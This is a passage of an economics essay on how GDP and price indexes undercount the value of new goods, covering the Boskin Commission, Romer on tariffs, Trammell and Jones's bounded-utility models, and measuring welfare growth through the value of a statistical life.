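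Brent Moulton and Karin Moses of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the CPI, replied in 1997 that the Bureau already removed more quality improvement from its figures than the Commission had recognised. Another critic, the economist Dean Baker, applied the claimed error to earlier periods. An error of 1.1 points a year compounds to 47 percent over 35 years, which would make Americans of 1960 about a third poorer, relative to those of 1995, than official figures imply. A defender of the estimate can accept that, since families in 1960 lacked many later goods. But over two centuries the error compounds to a factor of nine, and incomes around 1800 would then have been too low to buy enough food. So the error cannot have been that large throughout, at least if real income is meant to measure how much people could buy of the goods available to them.

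Robert Gordon, a member of the Commission, later found with Todd vanGoethem that the CPI had understated the rise in rents for much of the twentieth century, an error in the opposite direction. But Moulton reviewed the question again in 2018, after the Bureau had changed several of its methods, and still put the CPI's overall overstatement of inflation at about 0.85 percentage points a year.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues used a more systematic method in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019). When a better product replaces an old one, agencies often assume that the old product's price would have moved in line with similar products that stayed on sale. But those are the products that nobody improved on that year, so the agency understates the gain. Because the researchers could not observe every product, they treated each new business site as a source of new products and measured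 how much market share existing sites lost. They then applied the same logic as Feenstra's formula. If the elasticity of substitution is 4 and existing sites lose 1.8 percent of their market share in a year, the missing growth is 1.8 divided by 3, or 0.6 percentage points.

"Missing Growth from Creative Destruction" estimates that American statistics missed at least 0.6 percentage points of growth a year between 1983 and 2013. This is close to the Boskin figure for new products and quality, and the two estimates use quite different evidence, which makes both more believable. The newer estimate still depends on one elasticity, and a new branch of a restaurant chain may take customers without offering them anything new.

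### Why large gains need not explain a slowdown

American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only about 1.3 percent a year over the next decade. Smartphones and social media spread in that second period, so some economists suspected that the slowdown was not real and that statisticians were missing the new gains.

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson tested whether unmeasured gains from digital technology could explain the slowdown. He calculated that Americans would have produced about $3 trillion more in 2015 without it, far more than published estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of countries, and it had not slowed more in those that made or used more digital technology. For digital industries to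 account for even a modest part of the missing output, he found, they would have had to grow several times as fast as measured. Finally, he checked whether firms were paying workers to make things they then gave away, which would push national income above the value of national output. Income had risen above output, but the gap opened before productivity slowed and came from high profits instead of wages.

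In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf corrected the prices of computers and related equipment and found that this made the slowdown in labour productivity larger. The correction raised growth more before 2004 than afterwards, because statisticians had missed a lot of improvement in the earlier period too, when America made more of this equipment at home. They also argued that people get many of the benefits of smartphones and web search in their own time, which makes their lives better but doesn't show that firms produce more per hour.

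These findings are compatible with large unmeasured gains, because missed growth can explain a slowdown only if it increases. If statisticians missed one percentage point a year in both periods, true growth still fell by 1.5 points, from 3.8 to 2.3 percent. To explain the whole slowdown, missed growth would have had to be 1.5 points a year higher in the second period than in the first. That is many times the 0.05 to 0.11 points a year that Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute to Facebook. Aghion and colleagues found that missed growth had risen only slightly by the end of the period they studied.

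In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon argues that the largest unmeasured gains lie in the past, especially in the decades after 1870, when American homes acquired electric light, running water and indoor toilets and far fewer infants died. Official price indexes missed much of this. Ford cut the price of a Model T from $950 in 1910 to $269 in 1923, but the CPI did not include cars until 1935. If Gordon is right, better measurement would make recent growth look even slower compared with earlier growth.

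He makes a strong case about water and infant deaths, which matter to almost everyone. His overall ranking is less certain, because older inventions have had more time to prove their usefulness. People had a century to rebuild houses and cities around electricity before he judged it, but only a decade or two to find uses for the smartphone.

### What investors expect new products to earn

Productivity studies cannot value particular products, and studies like Hausman's cover one market at a time. In *New Products*, Mukherjee, Pellegrino and colleagues use share prices to try to cover all publicly traded American firms. They collected news of product announcements from 2002 to 2021, leaving out days when the same firm reported earnings or a merger. On the day of an announcement, the firm's shares rose on average 0.29 percent more than market movements would predict.

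If investors are well informed, that rise measures the total profit they expect from the product over its life. The researchers converted this total into a yearly profit and used it in a model of competition that treats firms with similar product descriptions in their annual reports as close rivals. The model estimates how much business rivals lose and how much consumers gain.

In an early draft, innovating firms gained about $18 to $20 billion a year and consumers $8 to $12 billion, while makers of substitutes lost $5 to $7 billion. The top tenth of new products supplied more than 85 percent of the total gain. The estimates have since changed a great deal:

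| Version | Total gain, share of GDP per year | Share going to firms | Implied gain to consumers, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early undated draft | 0.15–0.20% | about 60% | 0.06–0.08% |
| October 2025 | 0.2–0.4% | about 60% | 0.08–0.16% |
| Probably 2026 | 0.9–2.2% | about 39% | 0.5–1.3% |

The middle row comes from the conference version, *New Products* (2025). The highest estimate is probably the latest, because Bruno Pellegrino's faculty page at Columbia Business School dates the working paper to 20 May 2026. The evidence is weak because a website may update such dates automatically.

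The two later versions describe the same basic method and the same twenty years, yet the implied profits roughly tripled between them and the implied gain to consumers rose about eightfold. Because both rose, the jump cannot come from dividing the same total differently between firms and consumers. The researchers must have changed the data or the assumptions in ways that affected both figures, but the abstracts do not explain how. Until the researchers explain the difference, the study is better evidence that a few products account for most of the gain than of how large the gain is.

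Only the consumers' part of the gain is clearly missing from official statistics, because profits already appear in national income. It is well below the Boskin and Aghion estimates on the October 2025 figures, but about as large or larger on the newer figures. The method also has limits for judging unfamiliar goods. Its model treats new products as upgraded versions of old ones, at least over a single year, and does not capture how one product can make another more useful, as apps do for phones. Investors who have never seen anything like a product can also only guess at its profits.

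### Uncounted harms

In the early draft, the researchers assume that every announced product adds to the firm's value, and they calculate consumer surplus as a multiple of the firm's extra profit. The assumption is a sensible way to remove random noise from share prices, but a product that secretly injures its buyers would still count as a gain for them.

Leaded petrol went on sale in America in 1923. It stopped engines from knocking, which a careful statistician would have recorded as an improvement in quality. The lead damaged children's brains for decades, and no price index included the damage. Drivers didn't know of the harm, so their willingness to buy the petrol didn't reflect it. GDP also omits the damage caused by pollution from production. Nicholas Muller, Robert Mendelsohn and William Nordhaus found in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (2011)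 that air pollution from coal-fired power stations caused damage worth more than the value the stations added to the economy.

An agency can also overlook losses when products disappear. If a shop replaces a well-loved shoe with a worse one at the same price, the usual link misses the loss, just as it missed the gain from the hearing aid.

Buyers' mistakes complicate the comparison further. Reimers, Riedl and Waldfogel (2025), in *Information and the Welfare Benefits from Differentiated Products*, used hours of play to model how people choose games. In their model, fully informed buyers would spend half as much, and their consumer surplus would rise by more than all they now spend. The games industry's contribution to GDP would then shrink while its customers became better off. The result also means that many present purchases disappoint, so a demand curve drawn from them partly measures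 the benefit buyers hoped for rather than the benefit they received.

In rich countries since 1800, the uncounted gains very likely outweigh the uncounted harms, given how much longer people live and how few children die. This conclusion comes from health records, not from the way price indexes work. For a single product or decade, either could be larger.

### Goods that never arrive

All these estimates concern products that somebody introduced. In *New Goods, Old Theory, and the Welfare Costs of Trade Restrictions*, Romer (1993) asks what a country loses when an import tariff keeps new goods out altogether. Introducing a good has fixed costs, such as designing it or setting up a sales network. Romer points out that without such costs, every valuable good would already be in use everywhere.

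Suppose, as an invented example, that a country's engineers buy 1,000 imported gauges a year at $100 each, and every extra dollar on the price cuts sales by ten. Competing foreign makers sell the gauges at cost. A 10 percent tariff raises the price to $110 and cuts sales to 900. Buyers pay $9,000 in tax, but their own government receives it, so the country loses only what the 100 abandoned purchases would have been worth to buyers above the original price. On a demand graph, this loss is a triangle with an area of half of 100 times $10, or $500. Doubling the tariff to 20 percent would quadruple the loss to $2,000.

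Suppose a foreign firm is considering selling the same engineers a design program. Demand is the same as for the gauges, and extra copies cost almost nothing, but the firm must first spend $95,000 adapting the program to local standards. At $100 a copy, it would take in $100,000 and make a small profit, and the engineers would gain a consumer surplus of $50,000. A 10 percent tariff would leave the firm with about $91,000, so it would not sell the program there. The government would collect no tax, and the engineers would lose the whole $50,000, a hundred times the loss on the gauges.

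Few products are this close to the point where a firm would give up, so the loss across a whole economy is smaller. Romer calculates that it can still reach twice the tariff rate as a share of national income. A 10 percent tariff could then cause a loss of up to 20 percent, compared with a loss on the order of 1 percent if the set of goods is fixed.

While deciding which bridges to build in 1844, the French engineer Jules Dupuit saw that even a monopolist who charges the most profitable toll collects less than a bridge is worth to the people who cross it. A worthwhile bridge may therefore never attract a builder. Romer blames economists' long neglect of this point partly on mathematics, since models with fixed costs are harder to solve. He also blames a habit of thought that the philosopher Arthur Lovejoy called the principle of plenitude, the belief that everything that could exist already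 does. An economist with this habit studies how much people buy of each existing good and never asks which goods are missing. Romer counts Lancaster's theory of characteristics as an example, because it treats every new good as a new combination of existing characteristics.

People in a transformed future can therefore miss out on a great deal without anyone noticing. The engineers in the example cannot complain about a program they have never heard of, and no shop has a record of its price. A survey of their present preferences might find them content. But a missing good is not always a loss. Romer thinks that perhaps the great majority of possible goods would not repay their fixed costs, and some of the missing ones would have been as harmful as leaded petrol.

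The engineers could still find out what they were missing by visiting a country without the tariff. If the whole world had made it too costly to introduce new goods, there would be nowhere to visit, and an evaluator could only look at the obstacles facing people who wanted to try something new.

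## When no quantity of old goods makes up for a missing new one

The engineers who never got their design program lost $50,000 a year of consumer surplus, so a large enough payment would have made up for the loss. For some missing goods, no payment may be large enough. In the talk that contrasts new products with double-sized loaves, Trammell imagines a society called the Golden Horde, whose only good is horses.

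If the Horde's economists studied how well-being depends on consumption, they would probably find, as economists do today, that each extra unit adds less than the one before and that well-being levels off towards an upper bound. That bound is the utility ceiling for a society with only horses. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than a middling member of the Horde could be with any number of horses. This is impossible if well-being depends on a single quantity, consumption, that we can compare between the two societies. The American would have to consume more than an infinite amount, or the Horde would have to consume nothing.

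There may be no right multiple for how much consumption has grown over the centuries, and Trammell calls it "the common mistake" to assume that a better price index would give one. Suppose official figures put consumption per person at 80 times its level in Italy in 1500. Most people would much rather have today's goods than 80 times the goods of an Italian in 1500. Economists commonly infer from this preference that the true increase is more than 80-fold and that statisticians have overstated inflation.

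Trammell's example of the mistake is a proposal by Nordhaus, who priced light by the lumen-hour and reviewed the wider problem in *Quality Change in Price Indexes* (1998). Nordhaus suggested valuing a really novel good by its reservation income, the income people would need without the good to be exactly as well off as they are with it on their actual income. The difference between the two incomes is the equivalent variation. To apply this to the Horde, we would give a man smartphones, then take them away and ask how much money to spend on horses would leave him equally content. But if he prefers a modest income with phones to unlimited horses, he has no reservation income. Trammell adds that economists working on consumer theory almost never assume that a shopper limited to some of today's goods could reach any level of well-being by buying enough of them. He sees no better reason to assume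 it about people limited to the goods of the past.

### How many horses a phone is worth

A small example shows where the reservation income disappears. Suppose *c* units of a good give a person utility *c*/(1 + *c*), and her total utility is the sum of her utilities from all goods. One horse gives her 0.5, nine horses give 0.9 and ninety-nine give 0.99, so her utility from horses alone always stays below 1. Horses and phones each cost one coin, and people can own a fraction of either.

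Whether more horses can make up for the loss of phones depends on how much a person has to spend. Someone with 4 coins buys 2 horses and 2 phones, and her utility is 2/3 + 2/3, or 1.33. Horses alone can't make up for losing the phones, because the utility they provide never exceeds 1. Someone with 1.8 coins buys 0.9 units of each and reaches a utility of 0.947. Eighteen horses and no phones would give the same utility, because 18/19 is also 0.947.

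The compensating variation always exists. Before phones arrived, the person with 4 coins owned 4 horses and had a utility of 0.8. Once phones are on sale, she can reach 0.8 with only 1.33 coins, so she could give up 2.67 coins and be as well off as before. The equivalent variation is the extra money for horses she would need to reach a utility of 1.33 without phones, and no amount is enough.

| Income in coins | Units of each good | Horses that would do as well | Compensating variation | Equivalent variation |
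|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 18 | 0.85 | 16.2 |
| 1.98 | 0.99 | 198 | 0.99 | 196 |
| 4 | 2 | none | 2.67 | none |

For a poor person the two measures nearly agree. As her income approaches 2 coins, the compensating variation approaches 1 coin while the equivalent variation grows without limit. Above 2 coins, the equivalent variation doesn't exist. These results depend only on how she ranks bundles of goods, so they don't assume that 1.33 is a third more well-being than 1.

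Some applied economists choose assumptions that rule this out. *Individual Welfare Analysis* (2023), for example, uses quasilinear utility, which treats each extra unit of money left over for other things as worth the same however much a person has. Consumer surplus, compensating variation and equivalent variation are then all equal. The assumption is harmless for breakfast cereal, but it implies that enough spare money makes up for the lack of any other good, including the antibiotic Rothschild needed.

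### Substitutes and complements

In the usual growth models, too, enough of the old goods will always make up for a missing new one. Since a 1990 paper by Romer, economists have generally combined the quantities of different goods into one figure for consumption, using a formula that treats the goods as substitutes. In one version with two goods, consumption is (√*a* + √*b*)², where *a* and *b* are the quantities. A person with 2 horses and 2 phones then has a consumption of 8, and so does a person with 8 horses and no phones. A person with 10,000 of each does as well as one with 40,000 horses and no phones. A person who can no longer buy phones always loses the equivalent of half her income, whether she is rich or poor.

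Trammell treats goods as complements, meaning that more of one does little to replace another. In his model, each good can give people only a limited amount of utility, and total utility depends on spending per good and on the number of goods, *N*. Larger quantities bring people closer to the limit on total utility, and a larger *N* raises that limit. He accepts that real economies contain both substitutes and complements, so *N* should count only goods different enough that people cannot easily replace one with another.

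Spending records help somewhat in deciding between the models. When a good becomes cheap and abundant, people spend a larger share of their income on it if it easily replaces other things, and roughly a smaller share if it does not. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, cites work by James Bessen showing that the share of national spending on several important categories of goods rose as they first became abundant and later fell. The horse and phone example is set up to produce the same pattern, because the two goods are substitutes for people with less than one unit of each and complements for people with more.

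The evidence therefore suggests that goods are complements, at least those that rich countries have had for a long time. It can't prove that a ceiling exists, since nobody has observed a person with unlimited cloth. Also, an economist with data only from years when cloth was scarce might have concluded that it was an easy substitute for other things.

Trammell also looks for evidence in financial markets. Shares have paid much more than bonds over long periods, yet people still hold bonds, as if extra wealth would do them very little good and losses would hurt badly. When people decide how much to save, though, they behave as if extra wealth in a richer future will still be quite useful. The standard model has trouble with this, because it uses one number, θ, for how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as spending rises, and the two kinds of behaviour imply different values of θ. New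 goods could reconcile them. Extra money would do little for a person today, but in forty years there would be more worth buying. In Trammell's model,

interest rate = δ + θ(*g* − *n*)

where δ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption and *n* is the growth rate of the range of goods. Suppose the interest rate is 3 percent, impatience 1 percent and consumption growth 2 percent. An economist who ignores new goods sets *n* to zero and finds that θ is 1. If people's caution about shares suggests that θ is really 4, the equation balances only when *n* is 1.5 percent, which would mean that the range of really different goods doubles about every 46 years.

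We can't reliably infer the growth of the utility ceiling from interest rates, because too many other explanations fit the same facts. People may save because they expect their neighbours to get richer, or because they expect to acquire expensive habits. The puzzle may also come from looking at the wrong purchases. In *Luxury Goods and the Equity Premium*, Ait-Sahalia, Parker and Yogo (2004) used spending on luxuries instead of total consumption and found that the caution needed to explain share returns fell by more than a factor of ten. Their explanation relies on luxuries already on sale, not new goods. An abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* presents Trammell's theory as a way to alleviate the puzzle, and in his talk he said he wasn't calling it the probable cause.

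### A good that makes people better off and lowers GDP

If utility from each good is bounded, measured growth can also move in the opposite direction from well-being. Trammell and Jones show this with an economy that at first produces only food. Farming productivity and real GDP both grow by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and productivity in performing quartets grows by only 1 percent a year.

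Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth rates of all goods, weighting each good by its share of spending. When quartets are new, people spend almost nothing on them and growth stays close to 5 percent. But food becomes so abundant that more of it adds very little to anyone's well-being, and its price falls relative to the price of a concert. As people gradually shift their spending to music, the weight on quartets approaches 100 percent and GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease.

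In a world where nobody ever thought of the quartet, GDP would keep growing by 5 percent a year forever. After a century, output would be 131 times its starting level, compared with 2.7 times at 1 percent growth. The world without music would eventually have a GDP any number of times larger, but its people could never be better off than food alone could make them.

The result in this example doesn't come from measurement error. The quartets are introduced at a price where people buy hardly any, so statisticians miss almost none of the initial gain that Hicks's method was meant to capture. Even a perfect version of the surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which paid people to give up Facebook, would not change the result. Trammell and Jones also reject the defence that GDP was meant to measure production rather than welfare, because the world with vastly more of this "production" is the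 worse one to live in.

Trammell makes the oddity plainer with a version in which food grows at the same rate with or without quartets. Suppose people invent quartets, enjoy them for a century and then lose the art completely. They end up with the same food as a world that never had music, and nothing else. But their measured GDP is lower, because slow-growing quartets held down average growth while they lasted and their disappearance counted as a further fall. Real GDP therefore depends on how an economy reached its present state as well as on what its people consume.

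This cannot happen if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, under which people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions however rich they are. In that case real GDP rises exactly when people reach a bundle they prefer. But nobody has homothetic preferences. Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. The preferences in the horse and phone example aren't homothetic either. A person prefers 1 horse, worth 0.5, to a tenth of a horse and a tenth of a phone, worth 0.18. If both bundles are a hundred times larger, the preference reverses, because 100 horses are worth 0.99 while 10 horses and 10 phones are worth 1.82. Index-number specialists have understood the problem since the 1970s, but most economists who work on long-run growth assume it doesn't arise.

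### Ranking possible technology paths

Trammell doesn't think GDP's correlation with living standards helps us compare possible futures. He accepts that people generally live better in countries with high GDP than in countries with low GDP, that people in rich countries live better now than their ancestors did when GDP was lower, and that a similar correlation holds across good and bad years within a decade. But if we could learn which of two technology paths the world had taken by 2046, he thinks we should often hope it was the one with slower GDP growth.

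He supports this with a world in which people can invent food, then string quartets, then haircuts and so on. Output of the first good grows at 5 percent a year, the second at 5/2 percent and the third at 5/3 percent. If people stop after *n* goods, long-run GDP growth is 5/*n* percent, so each further invention makes everyone better off but slows growth. Yet within any of these worlds, richer countries can afford more of everything, bad years are those in which output falls, and each century is better than the last. An economist living there would see all three familiar correlations, but would pick the worst path by choosing the one with the fastest growth.

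Something like this can happen even if later inventions are not slower to improve by nature. If a fixed number of researchers must divide their time among more goods, each good improves more slowly. New goods are also expensive at first, so firms make few of them and learn slowly how to make them better. In a more extreme example, Trammell lets the output of each good become infinite at some date, and measured growth still never changes. By the time a good is free and unlimited, people have moved their spending to goods that are still scarce. Books are a mild real example. Anyone can now open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as she likes for free, so readers spend their money on new books instead.

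The same reasoning applies to an economy fully automated by AI and robots. If robots can make everything, including more robots, output can grow about as fast as they reproduce. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and Trammell sees no reason why machines should be slower. He therefore treats GDP growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate as a natural central case for full automation. But his middle range of estimates runs from one order of magnitude to twelve, since robots could also bring many new goods that grow more slowly than the old ones. He gives a further one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, holds GDP growth down before it has risen tenfold. Altogether, he thinks there is about a one-half chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times its present rate.

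The slower-growing half includes futures in which people are far better off than today, as well as futures that a government could push into the faster-growing half by making life worse. For example, if rent for unspoilt beaches came to dominate spending and slow GDP growth, banning those rentals would make measured growth explode.

These examples prove that a faster-growing future can be worse, but they don't establish Trammell's claim about the call from 2046, which is that this happens often. To support that claim, he would need probabilities for the possible paths of technology, which he declines to give because he doubts that people could agree on them. He presents his odds for automation as personal. Even so, an evaluator who ranks futures by GDP is relying on a correlation that nobody has observed, since we see only one path.

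Going back to fixed weights would not help. If statisticians valued everything at this year's prices, a technology that turned the oceans into orange juice would look like the greatest boom in history. Trammell suggests choosing a measure to fit the question, such as energy use to show how fast a civilisation is consuming its resources, or the value people place on avoiding small risks of death to show how well off they are.

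### Status and habit

Trammell compares people of equal rank, which keeps status out of the value of horses, but status could still inflate the value of the phone. If people want phones mainly because others have them, as many students seem to want TikTok, an owner may refuse to trade hers for any number of horses even though the society has gained nothing. The antibiotic's value doesn't depend on status, because it cures a patient whether or not his neighbours can get it. So the ceiling argument still holds for some new goods, but an evaluator can't apply it to a good merely because its users won't give it up.

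Habit is more troublesome because it can make a new good impossible to replace with old ones even if the new good never made anyone better off. Suppose a person has 2 horses, which give her a utility of 0.67, and phones do nothing for her except create a dependence. Once she has used a phone, she loses 0.5 whenever she is without one. With her phone, she is as well off as she was before she ever used one. Without it, even infinite horses would bring her only to 0.5, so her equivalent variation does not exist. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the general worry that the payments people demand to give something up may reflect preferences that have adapted to circumstances or been manipulated.

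Financial evidence can't settle this either, because people have a reason to save whether they expect new pleasures or new dependencies. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to compare users with people who never had the good, and ask about something other than how much they would miss it. The comparison is easy for medicine, since untreated people die sooner, but hard for a phone. If everyone has used a good since childhood, there may be nobody left to compare them with.

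### Do people run out of things to want?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers a post-AGI world in which those in charge are millions of times richer than people today. It concludes that resources would probably go to whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied, and that those wants need not be generous. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. The paper therefore accepts only part of a common argument about wealth. Many people suspect that selfish wants are easy to satisfy, because a person has one body and sixteen waking hours a day. Beyond some level of wealth there would seem to be little left to buy for oneself, so even a weak wish to help others should direct most of the spending.

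Forethought roughly estimates that billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Forethought calls this weak evidence, and it is even weaker as evidence about satiation. A billionaire who has run out of things to buy can leave the money invested, use it to keep control of a company, or plan to donate it when he dies. His low rate of giving therefore shows that he isn't very generous yet, but not whether he would still enjoy buying more.

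Trammell and Jones suggest that extra spending may be worth close to nothing to Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos, but that both men still gain when somebody invents a smartphone. If so, people can have all they want of existing goods and still benefit from new ones, but a survey of what the rich want now would detect only that they have enough of what exists. Longer life fits this account too, because no number of horses would have bought the 2,000 years of bliss, even though those years sound like more of an old good.

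A want that never satiates would be a better objection to the ceiling. If each extra galaxy pleases a collector as much as the one before, then enough galaxies will compensate him for the lack of anything else, and he has no ceiling. As he grew richer, he would spend nearly all his money on galaxies, and GDP growth would follow their supply. So whether there is a ceiling depends on the person and the goods. There seems to be one for apples, horses and probably phones, but nobody knows yet whether there is one for everything that very rich people might come to want.

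The dispute also bears on how much people will spend to prevent human extinction. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that people spend more on this as they get richer, because further consumption adds so little. Trammell points out that a steady supply of new goods weakens this effect by giving rich descendants other ways to enjoy their money. He concludes that people who care most about the distant future might want fewer new products for a while, even though such products are the main source of long-run gains in his model.

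### When the fitted curve says little is left

Suppose an evaluator estimates a utility function from what people buy today and uses it to rank futures. In the horse and phone economy, she finds people with 18 coins, who own 9 of each good and have a utility of 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. She concludes that they already have nine-tenths of all possible well-being, and that a million-fold increase in wealth would add at most 0.2. Trammell and Jones note that standard calculations with a fixed bounded function likewise make even explosive growth look barely worth having.

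Now suppose someone invents a third good with the same utility function and the same price. People spread their 18 coins over three goods, own 6 of each, and reach a utility of 2.57. They have passed the supposed maximum without becoming any richer. The evaluator measured the maximum for two goods correctly, but she was wrong to treat it as the limit for every future, because her data came entirely from people choosing between two goods.

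The mistake would affect her decisions as well as her forecasts. If she thinks most of the possible gains are already secured, she might accept a future that keeps today's goods abundant but makes new ones hard to introduce. She might also misjudge what we owe to later generations. Her curve implies that an extra dollar is worth far less to the rich than to the poor, so spending money now to protect a much richer future from climate damage would look wasteful. Under Trammell's model, she can still use the curve to compare rich and poor people today, which supports redistribution, while allowing that later people may have better uses for wealth than we do.

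The evaluator should also avoid being too optimistic about new goods, because much of the model's optimism comes from its assumptions. It adds up the utility from separate goods and lets people ignore any good they don't want, so a new good can never make anyone worse off. In reality, leaded petrol did make people worse off, and a phone that spoiled the pleasure of riding could too. The evaluator also can't tell from today's data how many more goods are possible or how much each would add. She can fairly report that people are close to the most that present goods can give them, but she can't say how much a future with other goods could give them.

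## Measuring whole lives instead of single goods

An evaluator who adds up the value of separate goods leaves out any she doesn't know about. Trammell and Jones propose a measure that needs no list of goods. A person who takes a slightly more dangerous job for higher pay risks the rest of her life, including its friendships, music, medicines and phones. An economist can therefore use the extra pay she demands as evidence of what that whole life is worth to her.

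The value of a statistical life (VSL) is economists' term for the rate at which people trade money for small risks of death. Broughel, in *Rethinking the Value of Life*, gives the example of a worker who needs at least $100 to accept an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying. His VSL is $100 divided by 0.00001, or $10 million. This doesn't mean he would accept certain death for $10 million. Cameron (2010), in *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life*, thinks the name has caused so much trouble outside economics that economists should drop it and speak instead of people's willingness to swap other goods for a tiny reduction in risk.

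Valuing the whole life avoids several problems that arise with single goods. Economists don't need a reservation price for each good. A student who uses TikTok but wishes nobody did would count it as part of a worse life, however much she would have to be paid to stop using it. Even leaded petrol should affect the measure, because people whose lives had gone worse would have less to lose by dying, whether or not they knew the cause.

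### From a wage to the value of a life

Let *W* be the utility a person expects from the rest of her life, counting death as zero, and let *m* be the utility she would get from spending one more dollar. If she accepts an extra chance *q* of dying, she loses *qW* on average. A payment of *x* dollars gives her *xm*. The smallest payment she will accept makes the two equal, so *xm* = *qW*. The VSL is the payment divided by the risk, *x*/*q*, and therefore

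VSL = *W* / *m*

Lifetime utility is then the VSL multiplied by *m*. Nobody can observe *m*, but people's saving gives some evidence of how it changes. Suppose a woman can earn 5 percent interest, and she is impatient enough to count next year's utility as worth 1 percent less than this year's. She will go on shifting money between the two years until she has nothing to gain by shifting more. At that point, a dollar spent next year gives her about 4 percent less utility than a dollar spent now. So *m* falls each year by the interest rate minus her rate of impatience, which economists call the rate of time preference. This condition is known as the Euler equation, and it turns the formula for the VSL into one for growth:

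growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + rate of time preference − interest rate

The calculation doesn't need a price index. If inflation is three points higher, wages and the VSL tend to grow three points faster and interest rates tend to be three points higher, so the extra inflation cancels out. In the 1970s, for example, the American VSL grew 9.6 percent a year in current dollars and 2.1 percent after inflation. Trammell and Jones get the same growth in lifetime utility, 3.0 percent a year, from either figure.

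### The American figures

Trammell and Jones take their VSL estimates for 1940 to 1980 from Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who used census data to compare pay in safer and more dangerous jobs. For 2024 they use the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million. They assume a time preference of 1 percent a year. Their interest rate is the return on short-term government debt (Treasury bills) plus one percentage point, because investors accept a low return on these bills in exchange for safety and convenience.

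| Period | VSL growth, % a year | Interest rate, % | Growth in lifetime utility, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

For the whole period, 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 gives 2.3 percent a year, which compounds to about a sevenfold rise over 84 years. The conventional method applies a fixed utility curve to the growth of consumption per person. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, did this with a curve chosen to make utility grow quickly, and found that utility had not quite doubled.

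The sevenfold rise is very uneven. Lifetime utility grew by a factor of 2.7 in the 1940s and by only 2.5 over the next 74 years. It is hard to believe that life improved by 10 percent a year in a decade that included a world war and then by 1 percent a year in the 1950s. For part of the 1940s, the American government rationed goods and held interest rates down, so people could not choose freely between spending and saving, which the formula assumes they can. Trammell also considers whether young men in 1940 set little value on safety at work because they expected to die in battle. He finds that lifetime utility still more than tripled between 1950 and 1980.

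The decline since 1980 is just as hard to interpret. Costa and Kahn studied men aged 18 to 30, while the government's figure covers everyone and uses different methods, so the decline may come from joining the two. Trammell himself doubts that extending the series this way is very informative. The web and smartphones both arrived after 1980, so this evidence can't show whether they made Americans' lives better.

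Trammell and Jones also tried assuming that the VSL rose in proportion to income, which avoids combining two sources. Under this assumption, lifetime utility rose about fivefold. The table shows how much that result depends on the interest rate.

| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Treasury bill rate + 1 point | 5.1 |
| Treasury bill rate + 2 points | 2.2 |
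| Treasury bill rate + 3 points | 1.0 |
| Treasury bill rate + 4 points | 0.4 |

If the interest rate is three points higher, Americans gained nothing in 84 years by this measure, and if it is four points higher, they lost more than half of what they had. A one-point change in time preference matters just as much, and nobody has a good way to measure time preference to within a point. Four extra points would be too high for someone who keeps her savings in a bank, but plenty of households borrow at much higher rates, and shares have paid far more than bills over long periods. Trammell and Jones say that accounting properly for risk can make measured utility growth negative, and that they are still working on the problem. They also assume that savers can buy annuities, which pay their owners extra while they live and nothing after they die. Without annuities, measured growth would be about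 one point a year higher.

The result for 1940 to 1980 holds up better. Trammell imagined that savers in those years could have earned about 7 percent a year without risk, doubling their money every decade. Even then, with no time preference, Costa and Kahn's figures imply that lifetime utility rose by 61 percent, against 46 percent by the conventional method. But the VSL may have grown more slowly than Costa and Kahn estimated. W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy argued in 2003 that it rises by only 0.5 to 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. Trammell finds that this slower growth narrows the gap between the two methods but does not close it.

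### What workers and savers must get right

The measure assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are. In *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)*, Payson, Dwyer and Payson point out that if workers already knew these risks, regulators would be wasting the money they pay epidemiologists and engineers to discover them. They add that people desperate for work may take dangerous jobs at low pay, so riskier jobs appear to pay less in some data.

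These errors affect the level of the VSL more than its growth. If workers always noticed half of the danger, the measured VSL would be half its true value every year but would grow at the right rate. An error that changes over time does distort growth. If workers recognised half of their risks in 1940 and all of them in 1980, the measured VSL would double even if nobody's life had improved. Unemployment benefits would have a similar effect if they made workers less desperate and so better able to demand extra pay for danger.

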